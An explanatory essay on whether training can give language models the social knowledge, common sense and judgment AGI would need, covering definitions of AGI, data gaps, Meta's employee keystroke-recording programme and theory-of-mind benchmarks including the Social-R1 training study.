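# Can training give AI the social knowledge, common sense and judgment that AGI would need?

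## What AGI is said to need: social knowledge, common sense and judgment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work that skilled people do. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Much of the current debate about AGI is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some researchers doubt that this kind of training can give a machine the common sense, good judgment and knowledge of how people live and work together that people rely on all day at work.

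An ordinary task can require social knowledge, common sense and judgment. Suppose a consultancy has promised a client a market study by the 10th, but the colleague writing it is running late and it will arrive around the 30th. Someone else on the team has to tell the client. Common sense covers what nobody would think to mention, such as that a study arriving on the 30th is no use at a board meeting on the 14th, and that an email sent late on Friday will probably sit unread until Monday. Social knowledge covers how people will react to the news. Missing a second deadline usually damages trust more than missing the first, and blaming the colleague by name may win some sympathy from the client but lose the colleague's goodwill. Judgment is needed to decide whether to call today with a vague date or on Thursday with a firm one, and whether to tell the client that the colleague has been ill.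 No rule settles these choices, and the team can't try both options in the same situation to compare the results.

### What each capacity is

Social knowledge comes from social-world data, which records how people talk, cooperate, bargain, manage, disagree and react to one another, along with the consequences when these are known. The consequences matter a good deal. For example, an email to a client may record how someone broke bad news, while the client's reply and later decision on whether to renew the contract show whether the approach worked.

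A learner should get from such records roughly what Burnell and colleagues call social cognition. They include in it reading cues such as tone of voice, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including when they are mistaken), and social skills. Their list of social skills includes deception and persuasion as well as cooperation and negotiation.

Common sense is harder to define. Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher quoted in Transform Industry's *Think like a child*, writes that it "has defied a single precise definition". A workable definition is the everyday knowledge of things and people that we assume nearly everyone shares, plus the ability to use it without being prompted. Some of this knowledge is about objects, such as the fact that they still exist when out of sight. For example, a cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel will wait at the entrance.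 That example comes from Cheke, Halina and Crosby, who wrote about common sense in the workplace for the OECD when GPT-3, an early large language model, was current. Other common sense is about people and overlaps with social knowledge. In their office example, papers that somebody put on a desk need processing but papers that fell onto it from a shelf do not, so a worker has to guess what somebody intended.

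An AI system can have a piece of common sense and still fail to use it. In *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a 2024 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, the computer scientist Yejin Choi described asking ChatGPT how long thirty items of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five items took five hours. It answered thirty hours. The error went away after the example became popular, but when Choi reordered the clauses, GPT-4 got it wrong. A month or two later, the model could handle that version too. Choi then described a shirt that takes three hours to dry and trousers that take five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying.

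A person who knows that clothes on a line dry at the same time doesn't need to be taught this again for each new wording of a question. A model might state the fact correctly when asked but fail to use it when the question looks like arithmetic. The models Choi tested are long out of date, and their mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models, but the distinction between stating a fact and using it applies to any test of common sense. A question that points to the relevant fact only tests whether the model has it, so testing whether the model will use the fact requires a question that leaves it out. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction by classing commonsense knowledge under memory and commonsense problem solving under problem solving.

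Judgment is choosing well among options when no rule settles the choice and there is no way to check it at the time. It draws on knowledge but is distinct from it. Two account managers could know identical facts about the client, the colleague and the contract, and one could still make better decisions year after year. Good judges often can't fully explain how they do it, which is one reason people confuse judgment with tacit knowledge (knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words). Judgment is also separate from skill in execution, since a model could write the client a flawless email when a phone call would have been better.

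The words "at the time" allow for checking the judgment later, once it is clear whether the client stays or leaves. Taste is judgment about quality or promise, such as which research idea is worth pursuing, and it may take years to find out whether that judgment was right.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Suppose a passage reads "I'm afraid the study will be three weeks" and the next word is "late". The network assigns a probability to every word that could follow. If it gave "late" a probability of 0.2, the training procedure calculates what small change to each weight would raise that probability, then makes those changes. Over the whole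 corpus, training adjusts the weights to make the sum of log p(next word | preceding words) as large as possible.

Choi points out in the Quanta Magazine interview that "correct" is an odd term for the next word a model is trained to predict. "Overdue" might have worked just as well, but only the word in the original text counts. This matters for social knowledge too. Unless the developer filters the text first, pretraining teaches the model to imitate tactful and disastrous emails equally, because people wrote both.

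Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers give it examples of good answers to imitate. People also give the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training shifts the weights toward answers that people like. To save human effort, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers let a model try things and adjust it toward whatever earns a higher score.

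For some tasks, an automatic check can produce the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. For example, a computer program can be run against unit tests (small trials that compare the code's result with the expected one), and a sum can be compared with the known answer. The message to the client has no such check. A rater can say which of two drafts reads better, but a rater who has never met the client is guessing how the client will react. Developers do build rewards for such cases, for instance with rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria.

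An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the finished model as a compressed summary of the text people produced. It concludes that training for good average performance makes a model more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare ones. A model may therefore do badly with small groups of people or with anything really new, and may give no sign that it is unreliable there. The largest models also cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. So a model that drafts this month's message to a client has usually learned nothing lasting from how the client reacted to last month's, though someone can include the old correspondence in the prompt.

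### What different definitions of AGI demand

Whether AGI needs these capacities, and how much of them, depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult and adapts human psychological tests to give a score out of 100, with ten points for each of ten broad abilities. Common sense is worth two points, which a system earns by scoring above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set of simple moral questions. Theory of mind and social science are also worth two points each. Top marks in any two of five American school examinations earn both social science points.

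GPT-4, from 2023, already had full marks for common sense and social science, and GPT-5, from 2025, added theory of mind. The definition has no entry for judgment. The closest is perhaps planning, worth one point, which the proposed tests check with trip itineraries and block stacking. GPT-5 scored only 57 points out of 100 because of gaps outside the social and common-sense items. The largest was in storing new experiences over the long term, where both models scored zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a system must match a well-educated adult across the whole profile to count as AGI by that standard, and that the systems researchers tested in 2025 did not.

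Full marks for common sense prove little, though. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary for an ability but not sufficient. Their sample questions also test the knowledge directly (does making a sandwich usually take longer than baking a loaf of bread?), so a right answer is better evidence of having common sense than of using it unprompted.

Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, give social matters much more weight. Social cognition is one of their ten faculties, and they propose to report a profile across all ten, so that skill at mathematics cannot make up for poor social skills. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and they consider a score below the sample's median on even one faculty a significant weakness. Judgment is again not a separate faculty, although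 parts of it appear under other names, such as confidence calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and the handling of contradictory goals. They class willingness to take risks, which surely has something to do with judgment, as a "propensity" and leave it out of the taxonomy. The profiles they print are for hypothetical systems, and they list social cognition among the areas where existing tests leave large gaps.

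The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and practised forecasters, sets a much higher bar and defines AGI by performance at work rather than by mental faculties. AGI must be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens.

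This definition doesn't mention social knowledge or judgment, but it probably requires more of both than the others do, because "every occupation" includes managers, mediators and head teachers. However, it allows a system to fall short on one task in ten, and that tenth could consist of the difficult judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues say their own definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A sceptic who judges a model by occupations and an optimist who judges it by psychological tests could therefore both be right about the same model.

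### The sceptical argument in steps

Many arguments that training will fall short have the same skeleton:

1. AGI needs some capacity, X.
2. X comes only from a certain kind of data or experience.
3. Training cannot supply that data or experience.
4. So training will not reach AGI.

The conclusion follows if X means the same thing throughout. Fjelland (2020) gives a strong version, reviving the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world and concluding that AGI is impossible in principle. If that is right, collecting more data will not help. A milder version holds that suitable records could exist but that nobody has gathered them, or that nobody can gather enough. Each premise can be false while the others are true, and different evidence counts against each.

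Whether AGI needs a particular ability depends partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions differ in how much weight they give social cognition. Beyond definitions, the relevant evidence is whether systems weak in that ability fail at real jobs. Cheke and colleagues wrote that AI without common sense would arguably remain a specialised tool that needs either close supervision or a workplace built around it. They also accepted that AI could advance far beyond its state at the time without common sense. Burnell and colleagues think a system with poor social understanding would probably do badly in complicated dealings with people, but add that researchers have yet to show this empirically.

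One can accept that AGI needs common sense and deny that there is only one way to acquire it. Children pick it up by handling objects and dealing with people, but other ways may work too. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compares AI with aeroplanes, saying that an artificial system can equal or exceed a natural one while working differently. He notes that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child gets pretty good at language after three years. He treats this as evidence about whether the human mind works like GPT-3, which is a separate question from what the machine can do.

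A model that has X without ever having had the supposedly essential experience would count against the single-source claim. The test for X has to use questions the model has not seen before, worded so that they don't give the relevant fact away. A sceptic who replies that the model only behaves as if it had common sense has changed X from being able to do something to being able to do it in a particular way, and needs a new argument that AGI requires X in that sense. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can accomplish and stay neutral about how it does so.

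A trained model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. If the model really has common sense, for example, then either common sense can come from a source other than the one said to be necessary, or training supplied that source after all. The test alone can't show which. A failure proves less than sceptics sometimes want it to, because the next model may have better data. The results of Choi's laundry question are hard for everyone to interpret. ChatGPT's errors disappeared one wording at a time, and from outside it is hard to tell whether the model was learning the general point or its developers were patching the popular cases.

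The claim that training cannot supply the data or experience is the most practical of the premises, at least in its milder version. Tests of finished models provide only indirect evidence about it. More direct evidence would come from listing what records of social life exist and who holds them, then training a model on such records to see whether it improves. For the late market study, this would require thousands of cases from firms willing to share them, each with the email, the client's reply and what happened to the contract.

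## Collecting data about how people live and work together

Language models learned most of what they know about people from public text, largely because it was easy to collect. This text reveals more about social life than one might expect. A novelist can state outright what a character believes and why she is hiding it, whereas someone listening to a recording of a real conversation would have to infer it. In advice columns and forums, people describe many quarrels with colleagues, landlords and in-laws, and dozens of strangers often argue about who was in the wrong. Court records contain both sides' versions of the same events, followed by a decision. Memoir writers explain why they acted as they did, although they are recalling their reasons years later and have reputations to protect.

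All of these sources are biased. Novelists choose events that make a good story. An advice column prints a letter from one party to a dispute and seldom reports whether the writer took the advice. Court cases come from the small share of disputes that people failed to settle by other means. A consultant who has to tell a client that a market study will be late can find plenty of tips on the web, some template emails and a few horror stories, but she will rarely find an email that a real consultant sent, along with the client's reply.

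Private correspondence sometimes becomes public. After the energy company Enron collapsed, US regulators released about half a million of its employees' emails, and researchers have studied them ever since. The emails show ordinary office life in detail, but only at one American company, best known for fraud, around 2000.

### What people don't write down

Much of the missing data was never written down. People settle things in corridors, on the phone and in meetings, and the minutes record the decision but not who was persuaded and who just got tired of arguing. A transcript would help, but it omits tone of voice, and "fine" can mean agreement or anger. People often don't write down their reasons because everyone involved already knows them, or because it would be unwise to put them in writing. The worst gap is perhaps in data about outcomes. For example, a client who doesn't renew a contract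 because of an email sent months earlier rarely says so.

Even when people do write about something, how often they mention it may not match how often it happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). Researchers at the time were trying to gather commonsense knowledge automatically by counting statements in large text collections, assuming that whatever people mention often must be common. Gordon and Van Durme's word counts showed that this assumption was badly wrong. "Murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" or "blinked", and "was late" far more often than "was punctual".

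The bias arises because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. A program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would rank murder as more common than blinking. Language models have the same weakness in principle, because pretraining teaches them how likely words are, which can differ from how likely events are. But they can also learn from how events are described. A reader of "for once, he was late" can infer that he is normally on time, and a model trained on enough sentences like this can learn the same pattern.

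The bias in what gets recorded probably harms social knowledge most by leaving out cases where things go well. When someone mentions a delay early, the client doesn't mind and the project carries on, almost no record remains, while a project that ends in court leaves extensive records. Someone learning from those records would see many ways to lose a client but few examples of the routine competence that keeps one.

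### Three days of talk

We can roughly estimate how much of human communication is public text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of text for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024). They started with the size of Google's index, around 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that comes to over 400 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads, each about 0.8 of an English word. After allowing for uncertainty in each input, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

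They then made two adjustments. They assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting a model's performance, and they gave this usable text extra weight because training on the same text several times still helps a model somewhat. This left an effective stock of about 4 × 10^14 tokens, which they expected developers to exhaust around 2028 if the trend continued. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) still relied on that figure a year later. However, such estimates depend heavily on which text is counted. Epoch's first estimate, in 2022, covered only high-quality text and came to roughly 9 trillion words.

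For speech, the best recent figures come from Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* They pooled data on 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Participants wore a small recorder that switched on at intervals (in a typical set-up, for thirty seconds about five times an hour), and researchers estimated a full day's words from the snippets. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. A 2007 study of 396 college students had found about 16,000 for both, so a round figure of 15,000 now looks a little high. Taking the midpoint of the newer averages:

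8 × 10^9 people × 12,650 words ≈ 1.0 × 10^14 words a day ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 tokens a day

In about three days, people speak as many words as the entire effective stock of public text contains. Assuming 15,000 words per person per day would shorten this by half a day.

Both inputs are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Babies don't talk, four countries are a poor sample of the world, and individuals in the study ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000. The text estimate also leaves out low-quality material, while the talk estimate includes everything, even filler words like "um". But even if only one spoken word in ten were worth keeping, about a month of talk would match the text.

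A harder problem is that most talk is repetitive. People ask what's for dinner, where the keys are and whether it's going to rain, and after a hundred million conversations about dinner, a model would gain very little from another. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, similarly argues that a physics student who reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 contain little new knowledge. We therefore can't infer from the size of the gap between talk and text how much useful knowledge the missing talk contains. But the size of the gap does make it implausible that public text is a fair sample of how people deal with one another.

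Some of the missing material is becoming easier to record. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web already holds video equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens. Video includes tone and gesture, though many of the people in it are performing for the camera. According to the University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?*, a 2025 study suggests that people are talking less than they used to, and the researchers suspect that digital communication is the reason. Conversations that move from speech to messaging apps leave a written record, but it is stored on private phones and company servers.

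### Logs, recordings and paid work

Logs from products that developers already run are the cheapest way to go beyond public text. A chatbot's log records what the user asked for, what the model wrote and whether the user rephrased the request, gave up or clicked the thumbs-up. These logs are enormous and cost little to store. For the late market study, however, the log would contain the request for an email and the final draft but not the client's reply, which goes to an inbox that the chatbot company never sees.

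AI agents, which carry out computer tasks themselves, can leave a more useful record. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in April 2026 that he wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Each intervention is a small sample of human judgment because it records the situation, what the agent was about to do and what the person preferred, though it doesn't show whether the person was right.

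Social media companies have records of real conversations between people. Meta trains on what its adult users share publicly, and Elon Musk's xAI trains on public posts on X, as The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag ‘broad’ scraping permissions for AI training* notes. The replies to public posts show how people react, but because the posts are written for an audience, they rarely include conversations that people prefer to have in private, such as telling a client bad news.

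Recordings of everyday conversation come much closer to what is missing. Tidwell and colleagues drew on 631,030 of them, which would be more than 5,000 hours if each lasted half a minute. Participants wore a recorder without knowing exactly when it was running, so they had less opportunity to change their behavior for it. But someone has to transcribe the speech, and half-minute snippets tend to start and stop partway through a conversation. The researchers also published only the word counts, withholding the recordings and transcripts to protect participants' privacy. Other teams can therefore check the calculations but can't train a model on the conversations.

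When no record exists, developers can pay someone to create one. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data supplier Scale AI, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" and that companies would have to work out how to produce it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the remark and adds that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025 and put Wang in charge of its new AI team. The main advantage of commissioned work is that the expert can explain each choice, which people rarely do during a normal day. However, the developer has to pay professional rates for every example, and the situation is usually invented. A consultant writing to an imaginary client knows she has no account to lose. She may also give a respectable reason for a choice and leave out that she didn't trust the client's finance director.

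Collecting work that people did in past jobs avoids having to invent a client. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs, and telling them to remove confidential material first, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*. This costs less than commissioning new work, and the documents met a real need. But a finished presentation doesn't show which earlier versions the boss rejected or how the meeting went. Removing confidential material may also remove the reasons for what remains, such as the client's plan to sell a division. This approach also relies on contractors to judge what their former employers would consider confidential.

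### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Recording people's computers while they work would capture the rejected versions too. Meta tried this on its own staff. On 21 April 2026, one of its research scientists announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in an internal memo. Software on US employees' work computers would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots in a set list of work apps and websites, including Gmail. According to the memo, Meta's models struggled with simple operations such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work", as Khaleej Times reports from Reuters. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

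Staff were unhappy. When one employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer. That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had just described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, so some employees feared they were training their replacements.

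A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by 3 June, according to Toohey's (2026) *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, and eventually more than 1,800. NDTV reports that organisers worried that the software could pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Workers handed out flyers and nicknamed the recording icon the "Eye of Sauron". They also complained about drained laptop batteries and a surge in home internet usage, according to RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Meta partly relented in early June, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions.

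WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that later that month a Meta engineer issued a security notice saying that anyone inside the company could access databases of MCI data. The data reportedly included private conversations. Bosworth had earlier called the information "tightly controlled", and an employee promptly wrote a post titled "MCI Data: Not So Tightly Controlled". Meta switched the programme off within hours and said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed anything. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place and that no outsider had broken in.

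Statements by Meta's managers don't make clear whether the data was useful. In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said the programme was collecting too much of the same thing, and that variety matters far more to a model than volume. The Jerusalem Post reports that he told a town hall in July that a review of the leak indicated no employee data had gone into AI training. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a Meta manager said much the same about the company's latest models. It also reports that Bosworth told a July town hall the data had been more useful than Meta expected.

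These statements could all be true, since data might be useful in a small experiment or for building tests without going into a released model. But Stone had said that training was the data's only purpose, so if none of it was used for training, it isn't clear what it was useful for, and Meta hasn't explained. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta says the programme hasn't been cancelled and that taking part would be voluntary if it returned.

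Meta designed MCI to teach models to use a computer, so it shouldn't be judged as an attempt to record social life. Clicks and keystrokes are only a small part of how people work together, and some, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, don't involve anyone else's feelings. But software like this would record the edits people make before they send a message, which an archive of sent mail doesn't contain. If our consultant typed "due to illness", deleted it and wrote "due to unforeseen circumstances", the keystrokes would show her making a judgment about her colleague's privacy. They wouldn't show why she made it, and if she then decided to phone the client instead, the record would end there. The private conversations that made the leak so alarming probably also had the most social content of any of the data.

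### Consent, privacy law and whose lives get recorded

Meta ran MCI only in the United States, in large part because of legal limits elsewhere. Italy prohibits electronic monitoring to track employees' productivity, and German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases such as suspicion of a serious crime, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026). Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought the programme would probably also violate the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He added that such monitoring shifts workplace power toward the employer.

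American employees had consented in a sense. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that Meta's staff agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. But agreeing to let an employer check a laptop for security problems is very different from agreeing to help train an AI to do one's job. Tidwell and colleagues applied a stricter standard even though they were only counting words. They excluded any study whose participants had not consented to analysis beyond the study's original aims.

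Social data is also difficult to collect because it nearly always concerns people other than the person who agreed to share it. An employee can consent to the recording of her own screen, but the screen shows messages from colleagues, clients and perhaps her doctor. The Next Web reports that privacy lawyers warned MCI risked collecting data about European employees, even though Meta had installed it only on American machines. Researchers can ask everyone in a conversation for permission in a study with a few thousand volunteers, but this is much harder for a company's entire email archive, which may involve tens of thousands of outsiders who have since changed jobs.

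Some companies have tried to use their terms of service to get permission to train AI on customers' data. In July 2025 the file-sharing service WeTransfer suggested in its terms that it could use customers' files to improve machine learning models, then removed the wording after a backlash, according to The Indian Express. Customers might well have been sending contracts and personnel files, which are close to the kind of material that public text lacks.

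Voluntary schemes are easier to defend but give a skewed sample. If MCI returned as an opt-in scheme, the employees most likely to stay out would be those handling dismissals, legal disputes or their own immigration papers. The training data would therefore include fewer of their conversations, which are among the most difficult in any company.

The records also leave out most of the world's cultures, or cover them thinly. MCI recorded only the US-based employees of one American technology company. The 2007 study of daily talk drew 87% of its data from Austin, Texas, and its much larger successor still covered only four countries. Public text covers more of the world, but Villalobos and colleagues put internet access at only a little over 60% of the world's population, and people who are offline write none of that text. These gaps matter even for something as simple as a late report. In some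 places a client will expect a frank apology and a new date. In others, "it may be difficult" is a clear no, which a model trained mostly on American writing may mistake for a maybe.

Generated data avoids the need for consent, and developers can let models practise on simulated people, but a simulation contains only what its makers or the model already know. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* adds that the diversity of human language is hard to reproduce in synthetic text. Synthetic text is therefore an especially doubtful way to make up for sparse data about some cultures.

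### Does the missing data make AGI impractical?

Some sceptics argue that AGI is impractical because the necessary datasets don't exist. They say that models need a great many examples to learn a skill, and that hardly any exist for many of the social skills AGI would need. For example, almost all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and the most important business and diplomatic negotiations take place in private.

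The premise about missing records is largely right, but some records were never made, while others exist and are private. A therapy session that nobody recorded is gone for good. The consultancy's emails, the client's replies and the contracts' renewal dates do exist, but the consultancy has good reasons not to hand them over. The Understanding AI essay describes much economically valuable knowledge as locked up in people's heads and in private databases. It expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from rocket companies or their partners, and so on for other fields, rather than concluding that machines can't acquire this knowledge. On that view, private data affects who builds a capable system more than whether anyone can.

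The quantity needed is a more serious problem. Suppose 10,000 volunteers let a company record everything they said for a year. At 12,650 words a day each, they would produce about 46 billion words, or 58 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest training sets at the time of Epoch's revised estimate had around 10 trillion. To match those, a company would have to record about 1.7 million people for a year, so nobody is likely to pretrain a large model on consenting people's conversations alone.

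But a developer wouldn't need to. A model that has already learned language, and a good deal about people, from public text needs new records only for what the text left out. For that purpose, 58 billion tokens of real conversation would be a lot. How much a model could learn from them depends on how many examples it needs for each new skill. The sceptical argument assumes that this number will stay very high, while the Understanding AI essay predicts that it will fall as models get better at learning from fewer documents. People can learn from few examples. Trainee therapists learn from textbooks, role play and a limited number of supervised sessions, although they start with twenty-odd years of dealing with people.

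So the claim is too strong, but money won't necessarily solve the problem. Meta is among the richest companies in the world and owned the laptops, yet it had to stop recording after about two months. If Bosworth is right that variety matters more than volume, Meta would also have to persuade many other kinds of organisation, in countries with stricter laws, to take part.

Data on outcomes is probably the scarcest. In a few fields outcomes are recorded almost automatically, as citations are for scientific papers, but at work people seldom write down which options they considered, let alone record the results a year later. Even a complete record would contain only the outcome of the option somebody chose. If a consultant waits until Thursday to give a client bad news with a firm date, and the client leaves, the record wouldn't show whether calling earlier with a vague date would have saved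 the account. With thousands of similar cases, one could compare clients called early with those called late, but consultants presumably call the touchy clients first, which would bias the comparison. A firm could remove that bias by deciding at random when each client hears bad news, but it would need a partner willing to explain this to the clients.

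## Training models to reason about other people

Working out what other people believe is one part of social knowledge that developers can train and test without using anyone's private email. Psychologists have studied this skill for decades with short invented stories, which language models can also read.

### False-belief tests

In a false-belief test, a character misses an event, and the test-taker has to work out what the character now believes. For example, Mary and Mike put a hammer in a wooden box. Mike goes out, and Mary moves the hammer to a cabinet. The test-taker has to predict where Mike will look for the hammer when he comes back. The correct answer is the box, because he didn't see Mary move it. Getting this right requires keeping track of where Mike last saw the hammer as well as where it is now. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tests like this in 1983, and most children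 start to pass them at around four.

If the cabinet has glass doors instead, Mike will see the hammer as soon as he walks in and go to the cabinet. The story has barely changed, but a model that has learned only the usual plot, in which whoever left the room looks in the old place, will still answer "the box". Textbooks and websites are full of such stories, so a model has plenty of chances to learn that plot.

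Early models did seem to rely on the plot. GPT-3 failed most theory-of-mind tests, and GPT-4 came close to human scores on some of them. But in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the stories could make models fail, and other researchers saw similar drops in performance. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey this work in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and conclude that the models' reasoning about other minds was unstable. A wrong answer to the glass-door version is a little ambiguous, though, because the model may have ignored what Mike knows, or it may have missed that people can see through glass, which is a gap in physical common sense.

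### Knowing what someone believes and using it

According to Song and colleagues, later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests but still make mistakes on slightly altered versions. They do much worse than people when beliefs change during a conversation, and they have trouble with questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Models also gave inconsistent moral judgments when researchers reworded a question or asked it in another language. GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

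The survey also reports that models have trouble predicting what people will do, and figures are available for a newer model. SimpleToM, a test from 2024, asks about a character's knowledge and then about the behaviour that follows from it. Suppose a shopper picks up a carton of sour milk and walks to the till. The questions are whether she knows it's sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. She doesn't know, so she'll pay, and paying is reasonable.

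In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave the test to GPT-5. It answered 98% of the questions about knowledge correctly but only about 73% of those about behaviour. On whether the behaviour was reasonable, it scored 49%, no better than chance. When the prompt brought in the character's mental state, it scored about 99% on all three. So GPT-5 could work out that the shopper didn't know about the milk, but often failed to use this when asked about the shopper's behaviour. Yejin Choi's laundry questions showed the same gap between having a fact and using it. Newer models may have closed the gap, but GPT-5's results show that a high score on false-belief questions doesn't prove a model will use what it knows about someone's beliefs to answer other questions.

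### Social-R1

Wu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research Asia, then tried to train models in the missing skill. They first wrote 800 multiple-choice questions, called ToMBench-Hard, and kept 700 for training and 100 for testing. In one, Jack is preparing for an exam in the library while his friend Emily listens to music. He tells her that the melody is good and that his headphones are great, and asks if she wants to use them. The correct answer is that he wants her to turn the volume down. In another, which resembles the glass-door story, Mary moves a hammer into a transparent box.

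People got almost 90% of the questions right. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 scored 61% and 59%, and GPT-5 scored 56%, although all three had scored 87% or 88% on an easier public test. Wu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had been matching familiar templates.

However, some of the drop may come from the questions. In the paper's showcase example, Isabella loves rainforests, her elderly mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. The answer marked correct is that she most likely invites him to a museum. Nothing in the story connects Ethan with museums, and DeepSeek-R1's answer, a rainforest trek, looks at least as good. In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter to an art gallery, which makes sense because the painter is the guest. A model trained on both questions could learn a new shortcut, which is to pick whatever the inviter doesn't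 like.

The training method was reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote five attempts, and training shifted the weights toward the ones that scored above the group's average. The score had several parts:

score = F × (2A + τ(w₁S + w₂C)) × L

A measures whether the final answer is correct. S measures whether the reasoning follows a set order, which comes from a psychological account of how people handle social situations: notice the cues, interpret them, work out the goals, then choose a response. GPT-4o judged whether the model followed this order. C measures whether each step is right, for example whether the model avoids inventing a cue that isn't in the story. The weights w₁ and w₂ rise during training, so the reasoning gradually counts for more, and τ sets how much the reasoning counts overall.

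F checks the format, and L drops when the reasoning repeats itself or falls outside a range of roughly 400 to 2,500 tokens. For instance, if repeated phrases make up a fifth of the reasoning, L is at most e^(−8 × (0.2 − 0.1)), or about 0.45. The rest of the score is multiplied by both F and L, so a correct answer can still lose most of its score if the reasoning is repetitive or too long.

C was the hardest part to build, because no automatic check can determine whether someone has read a social cue correctly. The researchers had o3 write model reasoning for each question and GPT-5 score the attempts of the model being trained against it. They used these scores to make 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning, then trained a small reward model on the pairs. It agreed with human experts on 87.5% of a sample of 200 pairs. But o3 does poorly on these questions, so the researchers gave it the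 correct answer before it wrote the reasoning. Elsewhere they criticise models for doing the same thing, starting from an answer and constructing a justification. Where the answer key is doubtful, as with Isabella and Ethan, o3 would have had to justify it anyway.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion weights. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
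|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard (100 test questions) | 34.0 | 48.5 | 39.8 | 62.8 |
| ToMBench (theory of mind in general) | 63.6 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| SimpleToM (knowledge and behaviour) | 54.1 | 92.9 | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 56.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 70.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 53.1 | 68.0 | 59.2 | 70.1 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84.4 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 87.6 |
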